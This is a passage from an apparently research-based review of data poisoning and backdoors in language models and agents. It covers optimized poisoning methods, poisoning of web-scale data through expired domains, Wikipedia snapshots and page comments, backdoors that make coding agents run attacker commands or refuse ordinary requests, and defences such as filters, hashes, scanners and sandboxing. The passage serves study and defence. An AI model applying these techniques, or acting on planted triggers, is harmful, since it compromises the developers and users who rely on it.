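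An agent's terminal command is closer to the biography, because the model must reproduce an exact address. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, this kind of attack did not succeed more often with more poisoned documents and a higher poison rate. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent that reached 20.8% with the rare string had trained on 50,000 poisoned documents. In the main experiment, agents of the same size trained on about ten times as many, at four times the poison rate, but reached only 0.3% to 9.4% across three runs. The main experiment's longer training, on 100 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, may have weakened the backdoor, or the single run with 50,000 documents may have been lucky for the attacker.

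Souly and colleagues suggest that dilution and faster learning work against each other as models and datasets grow together. If so, the near-constant count of poisoned documents depends on how fast models and datasets each grow. The models they trained from scratch received between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. Commercial developers often use far more. Wei and colleagues note that Llama 3 models trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter for the version with 8 billion parameters. At that ratio there is much more clean text for each poisoned document, but the model is no larger, so it is no better at learning from few examples.

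## What can optimization still add when the target is a neural network?

Simple triggers work on language models of many sizes, but an attacker who optimizes the poison might need fewer examples, hide them better, or do damage that simple poison can't. The attacker would first need a usable gradient for a neural network, which the 2012 method doesn't provide.

That method differentiates the conditions that a trained SVM satisfies. Muñoz-González and colleagues write the same calculation for any learner with parameters $w$, training loss $\mathcal{L}$ and validation loss $L$:

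$$\frac{dL}{dx_c} = \nabla_{x_c} L - (\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L .$$

The first term is any direct effect of the poison $x_c$ on the validation loss. The second is its effect through training, calculated by assuming that training has reached a point where the slope of the training loss is zero. A neural network's training loss isn't convex and can have many such points. Developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

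The matrix $\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}$, the curvature of the training loss, has a row and a column for every parameter. For a network with 450,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, it has about 200 billion entries. The time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a network with ten times as many parameters takes a thousand times as long. The attacker can avoid building the matrix, but the method still requires training to converge precisely. The attacker also has to retrain each time they move the poison, which takes little compute for an SVM with 100 images and a great deal for a deep network.

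### Running training backwards

Back-gradient optimization, which Muñoz-González and colleagues applied to poisoning in 2017, doesn't assume that training has converged. It treats training as a fixed number $T$ of small updates,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t),$$

and differentiates through all of them. A small change in the poison alters each update a little, and each alteration carries through to the end. The method adds up these effects, starting with the last update:

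1. Train for $T$ updates and keep only the final parameters $w_T$.
2. Compute $a = \nabla_w L(w_T)$, the sensitivity of the validation loss to the final parameters, and set a running total $s$ to zero.
3. Add the latest update's contribution to the total: $s \leftarrow s - \eta\, a\, \nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}$.
4. Carry the sensitivity back by one update: $a \leftarrow a - \eta\, a\, \nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}$.
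5. Undo the update by adding the step back to the parameters, and return to step 3 until training is back at its start.
6. Use $s$, plus any direct effect, as the gradient. Move the poison along it and begin again.

The second derivatives appear only in products with the vector $a$, and the attacker can approximate each product from the difference between two ordinary gradients, so the attacker never has to store or invert a large matrix. Undoing the updates, instead of storing the parameters from every stage of training, also saves memory.

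Reversing plain gradient descent this way is only approximate, because the original step used the gradient at the old parameters and the reversed step uses the gradient at the new ones. For example, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, one update moves $w$ from 1 to 0.9, and reversing it gives 0.99. After 100 updates and 100 reversals, $w$ is 0.37 instead of 1. With $\eta = 0.01$, the same number of updates and reversals brings $w$ back to 0.99, so the method is more accurate when the steps are small.

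Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked small spam and ransomware detectors trained on 100 examples, with the attacker knowing everything about the learner. On the spam data, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training set could raise the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and the error of a neural network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. Poison computed on one linear classifier did similar damage to the other and less to the network. Poison computed on the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

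They also attacked logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, using 1,000 training images. Less than 6% poison in the training data almost doubled the error, a far larger increase than random label flips caused. The attacker could also choose the type of mistake. In a separate test, less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the classifier misclassified them as 3s.

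The results were much weaker for a convolutional network, a common design for images, with over 450,000 parameters. The network was trained on 1,000 images to distinguish three digits. Ten poison images raised its error slightly but not significantly. In the same setting, ten poison images raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random label flips. Poison computed on logistic regression had no effect on the network, and poison computed on the network worked no better on logistic regression than random label flips. The attacker could now compute a gradient for a deep network, but following it achieved very little at a poison rate of 1%.

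### Imitating a mislabelled image

Some later attacks aimed only to make a network misclassify one image that the attacker picked in advance. MetaPoison (2020) did this by differentiating through a few training steps at a time and averaging over 24 networks. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) calculate that MetaPoison takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. Their own attack needs one trained network and roughly the time of a single pass.

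The attacker in their study can change only a small share of the training images, by amounts that people would hardly notice, and the images keep their correct labels. As they point out, an attacker without these limits could simply add the target image with the wrong label. Training on it would push the network's parameters in some direction $g_{\text{target}}$. The attack instead looks for small changes to other images that push the parameters the same way. It maximizes

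$$\cos(g_{\text{target}}, g_{\text{poison}}) = \frac{g_{\text{target}} \cdot g_{\text{poison}}}{\lVert g_{\text{target}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{poison}} \rVert},$$

where $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the sum of the gradients on the altered images. Ordinary training on those images then also lowers the loss on the mislabelled target, although the target itself is not in the dataset. This technique is called gradient matching.

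Altering 0.1% of ImageNet's training images was enough to make a standard network, trained from scratch, misclassify the target image. The attacker knew the network's architecture but not its initial parameters or the order of the training images. Optimization helped by concealing the attack. A person checking the labels would remove a mislabelled image but see nothing wrong with the altered ones.

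### Broad damage to an image classifier

General damage to neural networks remained difficult until Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found a more efficient way to compute the exact gradient through a whole training run, which they call a metagradient. Their algorithm saves the state of training at a few points. When the backward calculation reaches a stretch between two saved points, the algorithm reruns that stretch instead of reversing its updates. If it divides each stretch into $k$ parts, then for a run of $T$ steps it stores on the order of $k \log_k T$ states and runs the training $1 + \log_k T$ times. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, it stores about 30 states and runs the training four times.

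For ordinary training procedures, even an exact gradient was often infinite or pointed in an unhelpful direction, because the trained network responds erratically to small changes in the data. Engstrom and colleagues therefore adjusted the network, for example by scaling down the output of its last layer, until it responded more smoothly. These adjustments reduced accuracy only slightly.

They then attacked an image classifier trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and could change the pixels and labels of 1,000 training images, or 2.5%. Each step of the search trained a new network and moved the poison along the gradient of that network's validation loss. The attack lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same limits on pixel values.

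The poison also transferred to a standard version of the network without the smoothing changes, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. Error rose by about four percentage points for each percent of poison. The earlier attack raised error by less than one point per percent, the minimum that Suya and colleagues required of an effective attack.

Before 2025, attacks that poisoned 2.5% of the training data did little harm to such networks because their search for effective poison was weak. However, Engstrom and colleagues compared their attack with another optimized one, not with random mislabelling, so their result doesn't show how much it improves on a simple baseline. They also used metagradients to choose fine-tuning examples that improve a language model with 2 billion parameters. This shows that the calculation is possible at that size, but not how well it would work for poisoning text.

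### Text poison without the trigger

Text is harder to optimize than images because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word slightly. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, 2020) dealt with this by replacing one token at a time. They estimated how a single training step on a poisoned sentence would affect the backdoor, and used the gradient of that estimate to rank possible replacements.

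The aim was a backdoor whose trigger phrase doesn't appear in the poison, so that a developer who notices the strange behaviour can't find its source by searching for the phrase. The optimization started from sentences that contained the phrase and replaced tokens until none of it was left. The original sentences, used as a simple baseline, worked better than the optimized ones.

- In a sentiment classifier fine-tuned on about 67,000 examples, 50 simple examples made the model misjudge every negative test sentence that contained the trigger. For one of the three triggers tested, 50 concealed examples did so 49% of the time.
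- In a German–English translation model, more than 30 simple examples produced the intended mistranslation every time. With 150 concealed examples, some of them repeats, the rate was just over 40%, even though these examples could contain one word of the phrase.
- In a language model fine-tuned on 50,000 online comments, 150 concealed examples made nearly 20% of its texts about a certain product negative.

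The attacker needed some knowledge of the data and a set of surrogate models with the victim's architecture. The poison transferred to newly trained models with different random seeds, but Wallace and colleagues didn't test other architectures. The poison was also imperfectly concealed, since many of the sentences were not fluent English. Still, the 9% of the sentiment data with the highest perplexity under a language model contained only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples.

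*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient matching to pretraining for a benign purpose, to let the owner of a dataset tell whether someone has trained a language model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and response made of random tokens, then optimizes other texts so that their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the secret pair. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data.

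The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. The measure was how often a token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. For an unpoisoned model, the chance of this is 20 in 49,136, or about 0.04%. Even a few hits are therefore strong evidence that the model trained on the data, but they don't show that it would write the response.

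Poison amounting to 0.003% of the tokens gave p-values as low as $10^{-14}$ in the 360-million-parameter model. A simpler method, which scattered pairs of secret tokens through random text, reached $10^{-4}$ at best. But putting the secret prompt and response in the training data verbatim was the most effective method. Hiding the association weakened it, as it did in the experiments by Wallace and colleagues.

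The owner has to know the model's tokenizer and architecture, and train a surrogate first. The surrogates in this experiment trained on at least 20 billion tokens, at least twice as many as the largest victim. Poison transferred between model sizes, and larger surrogates produced better poison. For a victim with 135 million parameters, the p-value was $8 \times 10^{-4}$ with a surrogate of the same size and $3 \times 10^{-11}$ with one of 1.4 billion. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test transfer to a different tokenizer. The optimized texts conceal what the backdoor does, but they are garbled, and an off-the-shelf quality filter flagged every one of them.

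### Choosing better examples

An attacker can also leave the text alone and optimize the choice of examples. Wan and colleagues took this route because they considered attacks with higher-order gradients impractical for models with over 10 billion parameters. They wanted a trigger phrase to make a model judge any text as positive, and they asked which examples would teach this best to a very simple classifier, one that adds up a weight for each word or short phrase. If the trigger occurs $x_T$ times in a text labelled positive, and the classifier gives the text a score of $f(x)$, the gradient for the trigger's weight is

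$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{f(x)}} .$$

A text with three mentions of the trigger and a score of $-2$ gives a gradient of about $-2.6$, while a text with one mention and a score of 2 gives only $-0.12$. The best examples therefore repeat the trigger and have a positive label, but the classifier scores them as negative. Wan and colleagues replaced the simple classifier's score with the prediction of an instruction-tuned model they had trained themselves.

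The attacker needs this surrogate and a supply of candidate texts, but not the victim's weights. With 20 to 400 examples chosen this way, models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all negative texts containing the trigger, on average across 13 tasks absent from the training data. These results show that the chosen examples work, but not how many randomly chosen ones would have had the same effect.

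In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) measured what optimization can add when the target is a neural network. They fine-tuned an assistant model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 100 or 200 clean examples and between two and five poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to teach the model to refuse ordinary requests, write a destructive command, or agree to harmful requests. Within each test, they varied only the choice of poisoned examples.

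| How the attacker chooses the examples | Trial training runs | Refusal | Command | Harmful requests | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | none | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Gradient and similarity scores | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| Gradient and similarity scores | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best of many random sets | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Learned predictor | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

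The scores in the second and third rows estimate how much each example would contribute to the backdoor. They are useful if the attacker can do only a few trial runs. With 1,500 runs, they do no better on average than trying random sets and keeping the best one. Some other gradient-based scores did worse than a random choice, and three of them had no success with harmful requests.

One reason is that these methods add up the contributions of single examples, but examples interact. When Muhamed and colleagues built a set for the refusal backdoor one example at a time, keeping the best addition each time, the success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example had no success. Searching harder for high scores can even make the attack less successful. On a smaller model, expanding the pool of candidates from 900 to 50,000 raised the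 scores of the chosen examples but lowered the success rate from 36% to 16%.

The researchers' own method, SAILS, trains a small text model on the results of trial runs to predict how well a whole set of poisoned examples will work. It uses those predictions to rank hundreds of thousands of possible sets, then tests the most promising ones. It needs no gradients or weights from the victim model. On Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that they could fine-tune only through a public interface, a pair of poisoned examples chosen with 200 trial runs succeeded 72% of the time. Random pairs averaged 16%, and the best of 200 random pairs reached 46%.

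This attacker still needs the victim's base model and clean data, or good substitutes for them, because each trial run fine-tunes the model on that data together with the candidate poison. Sets chosen for the Llama model transferred only modestly to other models. They beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models for two of the payloads, and on four of nine for the destructive command. The poison's success also depended on how the developer trained the model. After Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, the same sets failed completely when each update used the whole dataset, but reached success rates of up to 71% in some runs with ordinary small batches.

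### When the computation is worth it

The large gains from choosing which examples to poison were found with very few poisoned examples. Muhamed and colleagues used the smallest counts at which the attack had some success, because the choice matters most there. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% without a search for the best ones. An attacker who can contribute dozens of examples may have little reason to do 1,500 training runs to reduce that number to four.

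In pretraining, no experiment described here shows an advantage for optimized poison when the attacker can write the trigger and payload openly. Bouaziz and colleagues made the one direct comparison, and the plain poison was stronger. With careful selection, the gibberish attack might need far fewer than 250 documents, but Muhamed and colleagues left pretraining to future work. Trial runs would also take much more compute in pretraining, unless results from small models carry over to large ones.

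Optimization may help more when the attacker wants to change a language model's behaviour without a trigger, because adding more simple poison then gives diminishing returns. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poison at 0.001% of the tokens made the smallest model favour the attacker's product 3.0 percentage points more often, and poison at 0.1% raised this to 18.6 points. After instruction tuning, the increases were 1.8 and 7.4 points, so a hundred times as much poison had about four times the effect. The metagradient attack shows how much optimized poison can broadly damage an image classifier, but none of these studies tried a comparable attack on a language model.

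## What should a defender assume the attacker knows?

An attacker who writes a trigger and a payload into ordinary documents doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, base model or training data, or to have substitutes for them. This makes the threat harder to describe, because security researchers usually start by specifying how much the attacker knows about the model.

### What the usual grades still tell a defender

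Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* classifies attackers by what they know about the victim. NIST's 2025 taxonomy does the same, and separately lists what attackers control, such as the training data, the model or its inputs. Each gap in knowledge hinders an attacker who computes the poison by optimization, but most gaps hardly matter to an attacker who writes simple trigger examples.

| What the attacker doesn't know | Computed poison | Written trigger and payload |
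|---|---|---|
| Training data | Needs similar data | Needs only a rough idea of the kind of text |
| Features | Can't turn the ideal features into a real input | Only has to know that the model reads text |
| Learning algorithm | Needs a surrogate, and the poison may not transfer | Can't tell exactly how many examples to write |
| Trained parameters | Has to estimate them | No effect |

The learning algorithm matters somewhat even for written poison, since a higher learning rate reduces the number of examples needed. But an attacker who doesn't know the learning rate can write more examples. From a black-box grade, a defender can infer that a great many people could attempt this kind of attack, but little about how well it would work.

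Grading attackers by what they know is still informative for attacks that are hard to carry out. For example, *Inverting gradient attacks makes powerful data poisoning* (2025) ranks attackers by their knowledge of weights and architecture, and uses a worst-case attacker to show that an availability attack on a neural network is possible with poisoned data.

In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Capability is the main limit on an attacker who uses written triggers, who has to get documents containing them into the training data. Knowing how developers collect and clean their data helps with this.

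### Knowing how the data is collected

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do so. They first studied datasets that list image addresses and captions, leaving each user to download the images. Some addresses belong to expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains controls what later users download from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images.

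The captions are part of the published list, so this attacker can't choose the labels. To test whether that prevents an attack, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked images whose existing captions suited the attack and whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified the target image in 60% of cases.

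Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which many developers download as a periodic snapshot. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps any malicious edit that is live when it is taken. Because the timing is predictable, an attacker can make edits just beforehand. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. In other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

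For either attack, the attacker needs to know only a public list or timetable, and nothing about a model. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already poisoned two of the image datasets through expired domains, and found none.

No such list tells an attacker which ordinary web pages a developer will use. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* therefore estimates the chance that a comment on a randomly chosen page reaches the training data:

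$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is in the extracted text}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013 .$$

The first number comes from a sample of 181,857 crawled pages. To get the other two, the researchers replaced real comments with poison in saved copies of pages, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

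At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. But most of those pages have no comments. If the attacker skips them, the same numbers imply about 6,300 successful comments. In the researchers' count, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account.

The attack could be harder than this suggests. The sampled pages had all been crawled already, but an attacker may choose pages that a developer's crawler never visits. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so they didn't measure how many comments spam protection would block. The poison averaged only 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged roughly 1,700 tokens. Neither group tested whether 250 short comments are enough to plant a backdoor.

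Knowing which channel reaches the training data is useful to an attacker. The researchers examined over a million advertising slots in crawled pages and found no advertiser's text in any of them, so an attacker who bought advertisements would have wasted the money. Knowing about the filters helped much less. The researchers had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but this didn't significantly improve survival. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a single comment may make little difference to whether a page passes.

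Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web text before they train on it. The researchers tested how much of each kind of poison survives this step.

| Poison | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | Repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
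| Claim that one company is better than another | Claim | 65.3% |

An attacker who knows that the developer paraphrases the data would avoid random strings and write plain prose. The most successful poison in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was also prose and used a company name as its trigger. That poison might survive paraphrasing better than random strings do, but neither study tested this.

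Some groups already place content where developers' crawlers may find it. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, describes how the Russian-linked Pravda Network put manipulated material into open sources, including Wikipedia. The material's presence in those sources doesn't show that it has changed a model's behaviour.

### Contributing data or tampering with the model

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing the model directly, which requires much more access. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on coding agents, discusses both poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints as ways to make an agent run malicious code. An attacker who supplies a checkpoint can keep adjusting its parameters until the backdoor works, whereas one who contributes to a dataset has to wait for a developer to train on it and usually can't test the result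 beforehand.

An attacker can tamper with a model without training it. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a method that changes a finished model's weights so that a trigger makes an agent execute the attacker's command. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons is enough.

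The older grades of attacker knowledge fit an attacker who edits a model's parameters well, since nobody can edit parameters without having them. A developer that secures its own weights prevents outsiders from tampering with them but is still exposed to poisoned data. A company that downloads someone else's model faces both risks, because the supplier may have changed the weights or may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

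### Should defenders plan for the worst case?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to sophisticated attacks. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also studied web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and when the researchers looked closely at a few of the rest, they found tricks that are decades old. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with few queries, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

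Apruzzese and colleagues want defenders to consider the resources an attack requires, including the attacker's labour, and to deal with the most likely threats first. They think a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because such attackers are more common. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's tests, similarly recommends trying simple techniques first.

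This evidence mostly concerns attempts to fool a finished model. Poisoning is harder to observe because a backdoor may go unnoticed until someone uses the trigger, so we can infer less about it from a lack of known incidents. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they "cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

The main argument for assuming the worst case is that a defence can look strong only because nobody has tried to get around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested nine published defences against altered inputs and broke seven with attacks adapted to each. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) adds that white-box threats include black-box ones, since an attacker who can compute gradients doesn't have to use them.

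In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that a defender could use to remove unusual points before training a classifier. Some discard points far from the centre of their class, one discards points far from their nearest neighbours, and others discard points that have a high training loss or don't fit the main patterns in the data. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class. None of the existing attacks the researchers tried got past these filters.

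Koh and colleagues then gave the attacker an additional constraint:

$$\max_{D_p}\ L(\hat{\theta}, D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |D_p| = \varepsilon\,|D_c|, \qquad D_p \subseteq F .$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poison, $\varepsilon$ is at most 3%, and $\hat{\theta}$ contains the parameters the defender learns from both. As in the 2012 attack, the attacker tries to maximize the loss on other data. The new term is $F$, the set of points that the filter accepts.

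The attacker can get past a filter that removes isolated points by placing the poison points close together, so that each has near neighbours. Koh and colleagues prove that this need not weaken an attack on a two-class SVM if the set of acceptable points is fixed and convex within each class. Under those conditions, copies of just two distinct points can produce any parameters that a more varied set of poison points can.

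With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised a linear SVM's error on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and on film reviews from 12% to 29%, despite the filters. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might not know all this, but they want a defence to work even against one who does.

They also warn that stronger regularization can make a classifier more vulnerable. A flexible classifier can fit a few odd points without changing much else, while a strongly regularized one may fit the clean data less well because it is also fitting the poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that regularization helped when the defender could tune it on trusted data, so whether it helps depends on the attack and on how the defender sets it.

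Both sides have a point, because an attacker can adapt to a defence without computing gradients. Biggio and colleagues recount that in 2006 spammers began putting their text into images to get past filters that read only text. When designers added software that could read text in images, spammers obscured the images with random noise. Neither change involved computing a gradient. Similarly, someone who learns that a developer removes imitated chat transcripts can write the poison as a technical article instead.

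A defender can assume that the attacker has read about the defence, even if the attacker is unlikely to optimize anything. The defender also has to test for the right attacker goal, because a test that gives the attacker every parameter but measures only ordinary accuracy will miss a backdoor.

### Defences against an attacker who knows little

The experiments in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* show that keeping the weights or architecture secret doesn't stop simple trigger poisoning. Banerjee, writing for the policy institute IAPS, points out that poisoned data can compromise a model while leaving "no obvious fingerprints" in it. Secrecy does make it harder to compute poison for a particular model, and secure storage prevents tampering, so both are still useful.

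Filters can stop written poison, but the more of it an attacker can submit, the more effective the filter must be. The table shows how much a filter would have to remove to leave 100 poisoned documents, which were too few for Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack to work.

| Poisoned documents submitted | Share the filter must remove |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

An attacker who can easily submit ten times as many documents cancels the effect of a filter that removes 96% of the poison. Paraphrasing destroyed 98.8% of the gibberish poison, close to the highest figure, but left most of the plain claims intact.

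Poisoned documents are also rare. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter flags 99% of the poisoned documents and 0.1% of the clean ones. The filter will flag about a million clean documents and 248 poisoned ones. The developer can discard them all and lose very little data, but can't expect people to find the attack by reading them.

A defender can use provenance records to check where data came from and whether it has changed since, regardless of what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for every image in a dataset, so that anyone who downloads the images can reject those that have changed. Six of the datasets they studied now include these hashes.

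A strict check discards many harmless images too, because even resizing one changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A hash also can't show that an image was harmless when the dataset's creators collected it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot for a day before release so that volunteers can correct it. They estimate that volunteers would revert 90% of vandalism in that time, compared with 50% in five minutes. Even an attacker who knows about the delay may be unable to avoid it.

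Records are useful only if someone checks them and attackers can't forge them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset verified them. Software has had similar problems. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes four coding agents that requested a reviewed version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious packages with supply-chain integrity signatures.

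Backdoor testing looks for the planted behaviour itself. This is difficult because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes, backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. AI News describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct a trigger from what the model reveals about its training data. The scanner only needs to run the model, and the researchers tested it on 47 models with planted backdoors. The tester doesn't have to know the trigger in advance, but a trigger that covers many different file paths may be harder to reconstruct than one fixed phrase.

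Microsoft also found that frontier agents can detect the small weight edits that turn a model into a sleeper agent. The same inspection may not reveal data poisoning, which leaves no such edit because the developer's own training changes weights throughout the model.

The last option is to limit what an agent can do if it has a backdoor. Trent recommends treating coding agents as untrusted code, because they have the developer's privileges and can act with little human review. A machine that blocks downloads from unapproved servers would stop the payload in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, whatever the trigger was. However, users who ask an agent to set up software often need it to download something, so strict limits can also block legitimate work. Such limits also don't stop a payload that is only text, such as a biased recommendation, or vulnerable code that a person later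 runs.
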